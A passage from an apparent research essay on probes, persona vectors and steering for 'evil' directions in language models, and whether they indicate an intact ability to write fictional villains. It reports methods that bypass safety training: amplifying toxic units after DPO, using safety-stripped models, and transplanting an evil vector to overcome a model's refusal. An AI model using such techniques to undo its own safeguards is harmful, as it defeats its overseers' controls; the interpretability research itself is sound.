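Even careful controls cover only the confounds that someone has thought of, so researchers should also test the probe on data that other people collected for other purposes. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) did this in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, using five datasets on deception and five on sycophancy. Probes trained on one dataset often transferred poorly to another. The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them.

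To fix this, they recorded Llama 3.2-3B's activations as it played a range of roles, such as a spin doctor and a whistleblower, and found the directions along which the roles differed most. They trained new probes on only three of these directions, and the probes transferred better between most pairs of datasets. Having fewer inputs might itself have improved transfer, so they compared the results with projections onto random directions and onto the main directions of the datasets.

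Villainy may divide into clusters in the same way. Researchers could train a probe on violent, impulsive villains and test it on schemers. If the probe fails on the schemers, it has found a direction for brutality. Finding that direction in a model would be no evidence that the model can write deceit and concealment, which models have the most trouble with.

### Chance, memorisation and selectivity

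Qwen 2.5-7B represents a token with 3,584 numbers at each layer. A linear probe with that many weights can almost always separate a few hundred passages perfectly, whatever their labels. Accuracy on the training passages therefore doesn't show that the probe has found a dark-persona direction, and accuracy on new passages can also mislead.

One danger is luck. With 40 test passages, a probe that guesses at random scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of

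$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} \approx 0.079,$$

or about 8 percentage points. If researchers try 30 layers and report the best, guessing would give them about 66% on average if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real figure is lower, but by an unknown amount. Researchers can measure it by shuffling the labels among the passages and repeating the whole procedure many times, including the choice of layer. The real accuracy should be well above what the shuffled labels give.

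The probe can also memorise characters' labels. If passages about Joffrey Baratheon appear in both the training set and the test set, the probe can learn to recognise him and give the test passages the label it learned in training. Shuffling labels passage by passage will not expose this, because Joffrey's passages then have mixed labels and the probe has no consistent label to memorise.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes for parts of speech. In their control task, they gave each word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe could only succeed by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

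$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

For villains, the characters can play the part of the words. Take 20 villains and 20 other characters, with 50 passages each. Use 40 passages per character for training and 10 for testing. For the control task, choose half the villains and half the others at random and label all their passages "A", then label everyone else's "B". These labels have nothing to do with malice. Suppose two probes give the following results, where the second has a penalty on large weights that makes memorising harder:

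| | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted probe | 96% | 91% | 5 points |
| Restricted probe | 88% | 56% | 32 points |

The unrestricted probe scores 96%, but it does nearly as well on arbitrary labels, so its accuracy could come almost entirely from recognising characters. The restricted probe is less accurate but provides better evidence. Testing both probes on characters absent from the training set would also help, because the probes cannot have memorised them. If the unrestricted probe drops to 70% on these characters, its original score came mostly from memorisation.

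High selectivity doesn't rule out the confounds in the previous section, though. A probe that only detects threats would do well on the real labels, since villains make more threats, and badly on the random ones. It would be highly selective without detecting motive or concealment. Selectivity tests whether the probe has found a pattern shared across characters, but identifying that pattern requires matched examples.

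Another useful baseline is an untrained model with the same architecture but random parameters. Its activations still depend on the words in a passage, though it has learned nothing about people or stories. If a probe on the untrained model reaches 90% accuracy, then 96% on the trained one is much less impressive. It also helps to run the same probe on the base model, because a direction that is equally decodable before and after post-training can't explain why the two models write differently.

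### Whether the direction holds outside the assistant's voice

Most persona vectors come from a model answering questions as an assistant. When a model writes a villain in a novel, it is voicing another character, often within a narrator's account, so the same direction may not represent malice in both settings.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tests this assumption by extracting trait vectors again while the model plays different personas. It finds that the model encodes the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the persona, and that the differences are consistent across traits and personas. The effects of steering and the performance of probes also differ where the vectors do. The paper concludes that probes and steering vectors may work less well the further a model moves from its standard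 assistant persona.

The toy model shows how bad this could get. Its probe, trained on the assistant's answers, has weights $(2, -1)$ and offset $-2.5$. Suppose that in fiction, harmless speech is near $(1, 2)$ and villains' speech is near $(2, 4)$. The two are easy to tell apart, but the difference between them, $(1, 2)$, is at right angles to the probe's weights:

$$(2, -1) \cdot (1, 2) = 2 - 2 = 0$$

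The probe therefore gives both a 0.08 probability of being evil. A researcher with only this probe might conclude that the model doesn't represent malice in fiction, although the model does represent it along another direction.

Real models seem to lie somewhere between this extreme and perfect transfer. Gilg and colleagues applied a probe trained on the default assistant's preferences to Gemma-3-27B while the model played an evil persona. The evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, so a probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have produced a similar negative correlation. Instead, the probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with the evil persona's preferences. The two personas therefore share part of their representation, but the shared part is small, since a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

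The meaning of the direction also changed with the persona. On the paired replies described above, the probe scored harmful replies 4.52 points lower than benign ones when the model was the assistant, and 1.15 points higher when it was the evil persona. The text encoder's scores did not reverse (−3.23 for the assistant and −1.01 for the evil persona), which suggests that the probe was tracking something in the model's state beyond the words. Pushing the model along the direction made the evil persona more evil but did not measurably change how evil the assistant was.

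This was a direction for preference, so a direction for malice may be more stable. But in the same study, Gilg and colleagues found essentially no transfer either way between the default assistant and a version of Qwen-3.5-122B fine-tuned to be a sadist. Transfer between prompted personas therefore doesn't guarantee transfer to a persona created by training.

To check a dark-persona direction, researchers could train one probe on an assistant giving malicious advice and another on villains in fictional scenes, then test both probes on both kinds of text. The fiction-trained probe shows the best accuracy to expect on fiction. If it reaches 90% there and the assistant-trained probe reaches 60%, the model mostly represents fictional malice differently from the assistant's malice, and steering with the assistant's vector would test the wrong direction.

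### Whether the model uses the information

A probe may pass all these checks and still detect information that has no effect on what the model writes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives a clear example from a small vision transformer fine-tuned to count black squares and rectangles. The model cuts an image into patches, processes them as tokens, and takes its answer from one extra token, called CLS.

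Huang and Chang trained probes to predict the number of objects in an image from the tokens at each layer. They also used activation patching, copying activations from one image's run into another's to see whether the answer changed. In the middle layers, copying one object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though probes predicted the count poorly from such tokens. In the final layers, probes predicted the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes on the CLS token also reached about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but that token began to affect the answer only in the final layers.

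Huang and Chang suggest that by the last layers the model has already moved the count into CLS, so the copies in the object tokens are leftovers. Similarly, a probe for malice at a late layer of a language model might detect traces of a judgement that the model made earlier, for example when it decided whether to comply. Counting rectangles is very different from writing fiction, but it is probably true of both that the layer where a probe works best may not be the layer where the information affects the output.

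Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied the problem in a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave it factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False". Their probe was an existing direction for truth, which separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They then did the following:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features.
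2. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe's direction.
3. They made a separate ranking by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature.
4. They removed groups of features and counted how many answers flipped.

The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still gave valid answers throughout, so the flips were not a sign of general damage. The gap was smaller on statements that weren't used to rank the features, at 12.2% for features on both lists and 8.5% for those only on the probe's list.

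Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction did have an effect, although the paper's title could suggest otherwise. However, the attempt to identify which features mattered from the probe's weights failed. Interpreting a dark-persona direction by listing the features closest to it, perhaps "threats" or "contempt", could fail in the same way.

In one set of 800 statements, removing the features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The intervention mainly made "False" more likely. It did not make the model honest, since accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing a villain direction might likewise make everything the model writes a little gentler without affecting whatever it uses to construct a villain.

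Many directions can separate the same two sets. Tiwari and colleagues trained an alternative truth probe with different penalties on its weights. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the version with the strongest penalty shared only about 4 of its top 30 features with the unpenalised one. Gilg and colleagues found several preference probes at right angles to one another. It is therefore misleading to write as if a model had only one dark-persona direction.

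Accurate decoding doesn't guarantee control over a model's behavior. Gilg and colleagues' probe was more accurate on Qwen-3.5-122B than on Gemma-3-27B. Pushing Gemma's activations along the probe's direction moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 1% to 99%, but the methods they tried on Qwen had no comparable effect. The methods could be the reason, since Qwen routes each token through only some of its components and may respond differently to a push at a single layer.

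*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) comes closest to studying fictional characters. It uses the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes extraversion and agreeableness. Llama 3.3 70B filled in a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 characters and explained every answer. As Tony Soprano, it disagreed that he feels little concern for others, citing his loyalty to his family. As Logan Roy, the ruthless father in *Succession*, it strongly agreed with the same statement.

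Frising and Balcells then prompted the model with these self-descriptions, recorded its activations and fitted a direction for each trait. The directions worked well as probes, cleanly separating adjectives from outside the questionnaire that psychologists associate with the high and low ends of each trait.

The directions were much weaker as steering vectors. When the model had to choose five statements about itself from a list of ten, steering could move it from introverted choices to extraverted ones. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no observable effect at any strength. Open-ended answers hardly changed either, although Frising and Balcells note that personality is difficult to measure in such answers.

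This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to control portrayals with a vector, because a request for a villain nearly always includes a description of the character. However, the vector was added only at the last token of the prompt. Adding it at every token as the model writes might have a larger effect.

### Removing the direction from a prompted villain

Adding a direction shows how it can change the model's output, but researchers have to remove the direction to find out whether the model uses it when writing a villain without intervention. The idea comes from amnesic probing, a method Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, which removes the information a probe has identified and measures how the model's behaviour changes. As Tiwari and colleagues recount, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model's task performance depended on that information.

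Removing a direction $v$ means subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

In the toy model, $v = (2, -1)$ and an evil reply is near $(3, 1)$. Then $h \cdot v = 5$ and $\lVert v \rVert^2 = 5$, so $h' = (3, 1) - (2, -1) = (1, 2)$. This matches the toy's harmless replies because they have no component along $v$. Harmless replies in a real model usually do have one, so setting the component to its average for non-villains is safer than setting it to zero.

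For the villain test, the model would write the dinner scene from a full brief that includes the guardian's motive and what he has to hide, many times normally and many times with the direction removed at every token. Removing it at one layer may not be enough, because later layers could compute it again. After the removal, a newly trained probe should fail to find the trait in the altered activations, but probes for unrelated properties, such as who is speaking, should still work.

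Readers who don't know which version they have would rate how hostile the guardian is, and separately rate his motive, his concealment and his consistency. There are several possible results:

- The scenes barely change. The model doesn't depend on this direction to write the guardian, or it has other directions that do the same job.
- The guardian becomes less hostile, but his motive and concealment are as good as before. The direction controls hostility, and the skills of portrayal depend on something else. For a model that writes villains as shouting bullies, the scene might even improve.
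- His motive and concealment get worse too. The direction contributes to the portrayal, or removing it damages the model's writing in general.

General damage is a serious possibility. Anthropic found that subtracting persona vectors while a model writes reduces the trait but can also lower its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The experiment therefore needs the same removal in scenes without villains, and the removal of random directions of matched size. If $Q$ is the average rating for a skill, the effect specific to villains is

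$$\Delta = (Q_{\text{removed}} - Q_{\text{normal}})_{\text{villains}} - (Q_{\text{removed}} - Q_{\text{normal}})_{\text{heroes}}$$

Suppose the rating for motive falls from 6.0 to 4.8 for villains and from 6.5 to 5.6 for heroes. Then $\Delta = -1.2 - (-0.9) = -0.3$, and three quarters of the drop for villains reflects a general decline in the writing. The heroes' scenes should be about as difficult as the villains', with secrets to keep and someone to outwit, because otherwise the difference could be due to complexity instead of villainy.

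None of the studies above runs this test on fiction. If removing the direction made the model's villains clearly worse, that would be the best evidence a direction could provide that the model uses it to portray them. It still wouldn't show how good the villains were to begin with, since removing a direction can make a mediocre villain worse as easily as a good one.

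## Checking whether the direction tracks writing skill

A direction is evidence that a model can write villains only if it is rarer or weaker in models that can't. Models at the start of pretraining are a good test because they can barely finish a sentence sensibly. If the "evil" direction were missing from them and grew stronger as their writing improved, finding it in an assistant would be some evidence of how well the assistant writes.

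Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran a similar experiment. Their data show how the direction develops while a model learns to write, although they weren't studying fiction.

### How early the direction appears

They tried to extract vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Checkpoints are saved copies of a model at different points in training. The first had processed 4.2 billion tokens of text and the last 6.1 trillion. At each checkpoint, the base model continued the passages about Alex described earlier, and they computed each vector using only continuations that GPT-4.1-mini scored above 50 for both the trait and coherence.

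Next they steered each checkpoint with its own vector. The model continued 20 neutral openings, such as "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business", ten times each. The steering effect is the change in the average trait score:

$$\Delta = \text{trait score with steering} - \text{trait score without steering}$$

Control vectors, which were either random directions or built from shuffled labels, had almost no effect when applied at the same strength. The real vectors moved the scores 3 to 10 times as far, so the effect is specific to the trait. But each continuation stops after 64 tokens, or about three sentences, which is too short to show whether a villain's motive lasts or his lies stay consistent.

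At 4.2 billion tokens the model's text was incoherent, and at 8.4 billion it was coherent but not evil enough to use. Every checkpoint from 12.6 billion tokens onwards yielded an evil vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues put this at 0.22% of pretraining. Averaging their results for individual checkpoints gives the following steering effects:

| Trait | First vector | Average effect before 100 billion tokens | Average effect after |
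|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 12.6 billion tokens | +15.5 | +15.5 |
| Sycophantic | 12.6 billion | +11.7 | +22.6 |
| Impolite | 12.6 billion | +19.0 | +29.1 |
| Humorous | 21 billion | +1.8 | +4.9 |

The evil vector worked as well in the first 2% of pretraining as it did later. The model must have become a far better writer over the remaining 98%, but the steering effect did not increase. Individual checkpoints are noisy, with effects between +8.7 and +20.4, but the effect peaked at 29 billion tokens, and the final base model reached only +16.5.

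Moskvoretskii and colleagues also recorded a pass rate, the share of responses to a trait-eliciting prompt that scored at least 50 for the trait. The pass rate is a more direct measure of ability than the steering effect because it measures what the model can do when asked. It generally rose during pretraining, but vectors from checkpoints with low pass rates could steer as strongly as vectors from later checkpoints.

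The other three traits are less awkward for the inference, since their effects grew. Humour barely emerged at all, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that it needs a grasp of context that the base model was still acquiring, whereas evil is "shallow and ubiquitous online". So a direction might track skill for a trait that is hard to express at all. Evil isn't one of those traits, because a single threat is enough to express it. (The humour figures also come from a weaker push, so they aren't directly comparable with the rest.)

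Samples from the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens show that text can score high for evil with little writing skill. Without steering, the model wrote that Alex, faced with business competitors, would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them, and that Alex then went through "the world of the living, killing and maiming". The judge gave the steered text 89.5 for evil and 61.6 for coherence.

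In a second sample, Alex finds a security flaw, raises an army and takes over the world economy to "force everyone to buy their way out of existence". This sample scored 64.9 for evil. In both samples, Alex has no reason for what he does and nothing to hide. These are selected examples, and of the average effects for evil, only the one at this checkpoint was not statistically significant. Still, a model that writes like this has an extractable evil direction even though it can't write a villain.

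Similar gaps between decodable information and behaviour appear outside the study of personas. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) cites work by Billa that tracked probe results through pretraining and found that task information could be decoded before it showed in the model's behaviour.

### What survives into the assistant

The second half of the study gives the inference more support. Moskvoretskii and colleagues added the vectors from the base checkpoints to the finished assistant, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. All 15 evil vectors raised the assistant's evil score by a statistically significant amount, so post-training had not replaced the direction with an unrelated one.

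These effects vary widely in size. The vector from 12.6 billion tokens raised the assistant's score by only 0.09 points out of 100, but raised the score of its own checkpoint by 9.69. No evil vector from the first 3 trillion tokens raised the assistant's score by more than about 5 points, while the one from the end of pretraining raised it by 11.3. Early impolite and humorous vectors had almost no effect on the assistant, although sycophantic ones from the same period worked fairly well.

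Part of the explanation is that the direction moved during pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Pushing the activations along one of the earliest vectors therefore moves them about 0.3 times as far along the final direction as an equal push along the final vector. If the effect on the score were proportional, the earliest evil vector would have raised the assistant's score by about 3.4 points. Steering effects needn't be proportional, but 0.09 is far below 3.4.

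This model's post-training has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table shows the effect on the evil score after each stage.

| Vector | Base model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted from the model being steered | +16.5 | +32.3 | +17.2 | +19.4 |
| Extracted from the final base model | +16.5 | +24.0 | +12.6 | +11.3 |

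Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that suppression happens mainly at DPO, and the drop at that stage is clear in both rows. But the drop is from a peak, and with vectors extracted at each stage, the model after DPO responds to steering about as much as the base model did.

The paper attributes the peak to the vector being easier to extract from models that follow instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the second row uses the same vector throughout and also peaks after fine-tuning. Differences in the test setup may contribute, since the base model continued passages about Alex, while the later models answered in a chat and were steered slightly more strongly.

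They repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. An evil vector from its earliest available checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens or 1.4% of pretraining, already worked on that checkpoint. However, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the Apertus assistant. Across all checkpoints, the evil vectors' effects on the assistant ranged from +0.03 to +9.15, and the largest came from a push twice as strong as the one used for later checkpoints. The final base model's sycophantic and impolite vectors each raised the assistant's score by almost 30 points, while its evil vector raised it by 4.5.

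The very early evil vectors were also weak on the final Apertus base model, so post-training can't fully explain their weakness. A later vector, taken at 7.7 trillion tokens, raised the base model's evil score by 11.5 points but the assistant's by only 2.6, even though it was applied more strongly to the assistant. Post-training seems to have made this assistant resistant to malice in particular. This resistance is equally compatible with the assistant's ability to write villains being intact but unused or being damaged.

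Results from another model family support the claim that such directions predate post-training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that a classifier could detect a misaligned persona in the base version of Qwen2.5. Its AUC was about 0.89, so it ranked a random misaligned example above a random ordinary one about 89% of the time. The paper also cautions that any recent model's pretraining data may include text written by aligned assistants, so a direction in a base model may not come entirely from human writing.

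### Which kinds of evil the model expressed

A single evil score can't distinguish a model with one kind of villain from a model with many. Moskvoretskii and colleagues came closest to addressing this when they sorted the evil passages by motive. They used four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister:

- **Instrumental evil:** harm as a means to something else, such as money.
- **Threatened egotism:** an attack on someone who has challenged or insulted the attacker.
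- **Idealism:** harm that the person believes a moral cause justifies.
- **Sadism:** harm for pleasure.

A language model labelled the passages used to build the evil vectors. Threatened egotism and idealism were rare at every checkpoint, while sadism grew during early pretraining. Apertus showed much the same pattern, including the growth in sadism.

This is weak evidence about range. The extraction prompts partly determine which motives appear, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge. One of their descriptions of Alex has him take deep satisfaction in the pain he causes, which is almost the definition of sadism. The model may have become better at following that description as it improved. The human check on the labels was also small, with only two real cases of threatened egotism.

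A label also doesn't show whether the motive works in the story. The guardian who spends his ward's inheritance and an Alex who kills his competitors for market share are both instrumental villains, so they would get the same label even though only one of them might be worth reading about.

The motives also depended on the format used to elicit the evil text. Besides descriptions of Alex, the researchers tried dialogues and short stories, using the final OLMo base model. They had to generate the example evil stories with a model whose safety training had been removed, because leading models routinely refused to write them. The vectors for the three formats had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.5, yet each could increase evil in the other formats. Instrumental evil dominated in every case, but steering with the description vector produced more threatened egotism, while the dialogue vector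 produced more idealism and very little sadism.

The model has several overlapping evil directions that favour somewhat different motives, a mildly encouraging sign that it can still write a range of villains. But steering raised the evil score by only 4 to 8 points in stories, the format most like fiction, compared with 19 to 26 points in dialogues. The model also produced usable text for extraction less often when it wrote stories, with 28% of the generated pairs passing the filter, compared with 72% for descriptions.

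### Bypassing toxicity without removing it

The idea that preference training leaves unwanted abilities in place comes from an earlier paper, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, by Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024). They used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019, less toxic, and then examined what had changed inside it.

Each layer of the model contains thousands of units that work in the same way. A unit compares the activations with a stored pattern and, if they match, adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. Some of these vectors make insults and swear words more likely. Lee and colleagues found them in four steps:

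1. They trained a linear probe to separate toxic comments from harmless ones, with 94% accuracy.
2. They looked for the units whose output vectors pointed most nearly in the probe's direction.
3. They trained the model with DPO on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations.
4. They compared the units before and after.

The toxic vectors and all the other parameters had barely changed. But many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the activations, so the activations no longer matched the patterns that trigger the toxic units. Lee and colleagues concluded that the model's capabilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed". To confirm this, they made the stored patterns of seven toxic units ten times larger, so that the units would respond more easily.

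| | Toxicity score | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |
| After DPO, with seven units amplified | 0.458 | 23.30 |

The toxicity returned in full, but perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, did not quite return to its earlier level. A model can therefore recover a behaviour without recovering everything it could do before. If DPO had also made the insults less apt or less inventive, the toxicity score would not have shown it.

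Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, later corrected the explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They copied activations from models after DPO into the same models before DPO to see which units accounted for the change. Across four models, the toxic units explained between 2.5% and 24% of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts spread over all the units of this kind, and roughly half of the units moved slightly towards toxicity.

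Yang and colleagues still conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked". That may be right for toxic language, but their correction weakens the analogy with villains. A shift spread over every unit could also affect whatever the model uses to write motives and lies, whereas switching off a few toxic units would probably have left everything else working as before. In their experiments, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by about 7% in GPT-2 Medium and roughly doubled in Llama-3.1-8B. This shows that DPO can change other things while hiding a behaviour, but not that the models became worse storytellers, because predicting encyclopedia sentences is different from writing fiction.

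### Why an intact direction can coexist with a damaged skill

Showing that post-training did not erase the direction does not establish that it left the skill undamaged, because the skill depends on what the model does with many such representations over the length of a scene. *Represented but misread* (2026) makes a related distinction, for models that judge texts, between how the model encodes information and how it reads that information out into an answer. Post-training can change the second step.

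OLMo-3-7B allows a direct comparison because a separate group studied how varied its stories are. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) collected 16 responses to each prompt from the base model and from each of its post-trained versions. They measured how much the responses differed in meaning and estimated how many were effectively distinct. On creative-writing prompts, the base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories out of 16, and the finished assistant about 2.6. Yet a language model judge preferred the assistant's stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons.

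Post-training made this model's stories better on average but much more alike, while the evil direction remained usable throughout. Averaged over 15 tasks, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% of the base model's variety in meaning, and DPO removed another 23%. Yet the evil vector's effect rose during supervised fine-tuning, so anyone who used the direction's strength to measure the model's range would have wrongly concluded that the range had grown.

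Karouzos and colleagues measured what the assistant writes when given the same short prompt repeatedly, so their results don't prove that it has lost the ability to write varied stories. A more detailed brief might bring out more variety. They also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the lack of variety in a sibling model trained to reason. Turning the reasoning off recovered only a little variety in its stories, so they attribute the loss to the model's parameters. They didn't examine villains separately.

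The experiment by Jun and colleagues on the larger OLMo-3.1-32B included immoral characters, and DPO cut fidelity to the profiles of these characters by nearly half. In the 7B model, DPO also cut the effect of the base model's evil vector by nearly half, so one might argue that the direction tracks writing skill.

The match is probably a coincidence. The steering effect measures how readily the model gives malicious answers to neutral questions, which is what preference data discourages most directly. Fidelity depends on keeping a character's goals and personality consistent for 18 turns. Over the same DPO stage, the larger model got better at telling stories about immoral characters. To settle this, researchers would need to measure steering and portrayal in the same model at every stage and check whether they rise and fall together across many models.

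### How far each kind of evidence moves the odds

In the earlier example, researchers would find a dark-persona direction in 95% of models with an intact ability to write villains and in 90% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, so finding the direction multiplies the odds that a model's ability is intact by about 1.06.

Now suppose that there is also a writing test, in which readers judge a varied set of villains, and that 80% of the intact models and 10% of the others would pass it. All four figures are invented. For a model with even odds of being intact, passing the test gives

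$$\frac{0.80}{0.10} \times \frac{0.5}{0.5} = 8,$$

or odds of 8 to 1, which is a probability of $8/9 \approx 89\%$. The same calculation for each possible result gives:

| Result | Probability if intact | Probability if not intact | Likelihood ratio | A 50% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction found | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Direction not found | 5% | 10% | 0.50 | 33% |
| Writing test passed | 80% | 10% | 8.00 | 89% |
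| Writing test failed | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 18% |

The test is more informative because models that can no longer write villains well would usually fail it. Even if 30% of them passed, a pass would still raise the probability that a model's ability is intact from 50% to about 73%.

The OLMo checkpoints provide a rough check on the 90% guess for the direction. Suppose that none of the nine checkpoints before 100 billion tokens could write a decent villain and that all eight later ones could. Researchers found an evil vector in seven of the first group and all of the second. The likelihood ratio is then $1 \div (7/9) \approx 1.29$, which raises a 50% prior to 56%.

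Even this probably overstates the value of the direction in an assistant. The two checkpoints without a vector could hardly write at all, whereas an assistant that has lost some of its ability to write villains is still fluent. Researchers could almost certainly extract a direction from it if it agreed to write the examples.

Collecting more directions doesn't help much either. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would raise a probability of 50% to about 63%. But vectors for evil, cruelty and manipulativeness from the same model are far from independent, because a single general understanding of malice could produce all of them.

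The second row of the table should be interpreted carefully because researchers can fail to find a direction for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities. When Zeng and colleagues tried to extract an evil vector from gpt-oss-20b, the model refused to write any evil examples, so they had nothing to average. They then extracted a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model and added it to the original, and the trait appeared.

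In a milder case from the OLMo study, the supervised fine-tuned model's own impolite vector had almost no effect on it (+2.5), but the base model's impolite vector, applied more strongly and at a different layer, raised its score by 20 points. An extraction may fail only because the model wouldn't produce good examples or because the researchers chose the wrong settings. Such a failure shouldn't lower the estimate to 33%.

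## Reading a successful steering experiment

Much of the case for a hidden villain-writing ability relies on steering experiments, and how much a successful one shows depends on what the researchers measured.

### What the trait and coherence scores measure

In most of these studies, steering counts as successful if another language model rates the text high for the trait and not too low for coherence. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instructions for both ratings, which follow the method of Chen and colleagues.

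The trait-score instructions define evil as actively seeking to harm, manipulate or cause suffering out of malice and hatred, and the judge is to consider only whether the answer shows this. The guardian steals for money and covers it with good manners, so he would probably score low even in a superb scene.

On the coherence scale, 0 means the text isn't valid English, 50 means it rambles, and 100 means the model clearly understood the question. The judge ignores whether the answer is correct or logical, so a cartoon villain can get full marks on both scales.

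The final score is an average over the numbers the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to 70, 0.3 to 80 and 0.2 to 90, the score is

$$0.5 \times 70 + 0.3 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 90 = 77.$$

Izawa and colleagues checked the judge against three people, who chose the answer with more of the trait, or the more coherent one, from pairs of answers. They agreed with the judge on 92.8% of the trait comparisons and 91.7% of the coherence comparisons. For evil, the figures were 86.7% and 80%. But each pair matched an answer that scored above 80 with one that scored between 10 and 30, and there were only ten pairs per persona for each score. The check therefore shows that the judge can tell a lot of evil from a little, but not whether it can tell a well-written villain from an exaggerated one.

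### Steering compared with prompting

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) is one of the broadest comparisons of steering and prompting. It covers 50 behaviours, from formatting habits to impersonating Marie Curie. The misalignment group includes deception, manipulation and the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

For each behaviour, they built a steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B from 200 examples. They compared the steered answers with those of the same model when a short prompt told it who to be. GPT-4.1 gave the following average trait scores:

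| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge that makes up an identity. A villain in a novel has a past, a plan and secrets as well as a disposition, so he is more like a specific person, such as Marie Curie, than a trait, such as neuroticism. The lower rows of the table may therefore be a better guide to villains than the misalignment row.

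The misalignment average also combines very different results. Steering raised hallucination scores by over 60 points relative to prompting, but it produced less psychopathy in Llama than prompting did. Bas and Novak excluded refusals from the averages, so the scores cover only answers in which the model complied.

Steered text scored much lower than prompted text on average. Its coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, and its relevance to the question was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. However, these averages cover all trials, at steering strengths from 1 to 20. Coherence fell steadily as the strength increased and approached zero at the top of the range, so the averages probably include many settings that nobody would choose. For example, a coherence of 80 at five strengths and 39 at the other fifteen would also average about 49.

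The trait scores may have the same problem, because Bas and Novak don't state which steering strengths the averages include. Their separate analysis of steering strength also gives a different ranking. Archetypes and formatting habits had the highest peaks in that analysis, with personality traits and misalignment behaviours lower, but the table puts personality traits well ahead of archetypes. Public figures do badly in both, so that result is more secure than the rest of the ranking.

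Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, chose the steering strength more carefully. For each of 36 writing styles, they searched for the setting with the highest trait score that kept average coherence at 75 or above. Some styles still failed. Styles that affect a whole text, such as a formal tone or bullet points, were among the most steerable in both models, while rhyme and screenplay format, which need specific elements in specific places, were among the least.

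Concealment, like rhyme, probably depends on what happens at particular points in the text. The guardian's lie matters most when the lawyer asks about the accounts, but a vector added equally to every token doesn't single out that moment. Subbiah and colleagues also found that many styles weakened when they moved from short questions to summaries and emails, so a vector that works on a question about a lost wallet may be much weaker in a chapter of a novel.

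Bas and Novak found no relationship between how clearly the evil examples differ from the harmless ones and how well steering works. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between this separation and the steered trait score was −0.045, which accounts for about 0.2% of the variation.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests a better predictor, which is whether the differences between paired examples point the same way. One can measure this by dividing the average length of the individual differences by the length of their average:

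$$M = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert \Delta_k \rVert}{\lVert \text{average of } \Delta_k \rVert}$$

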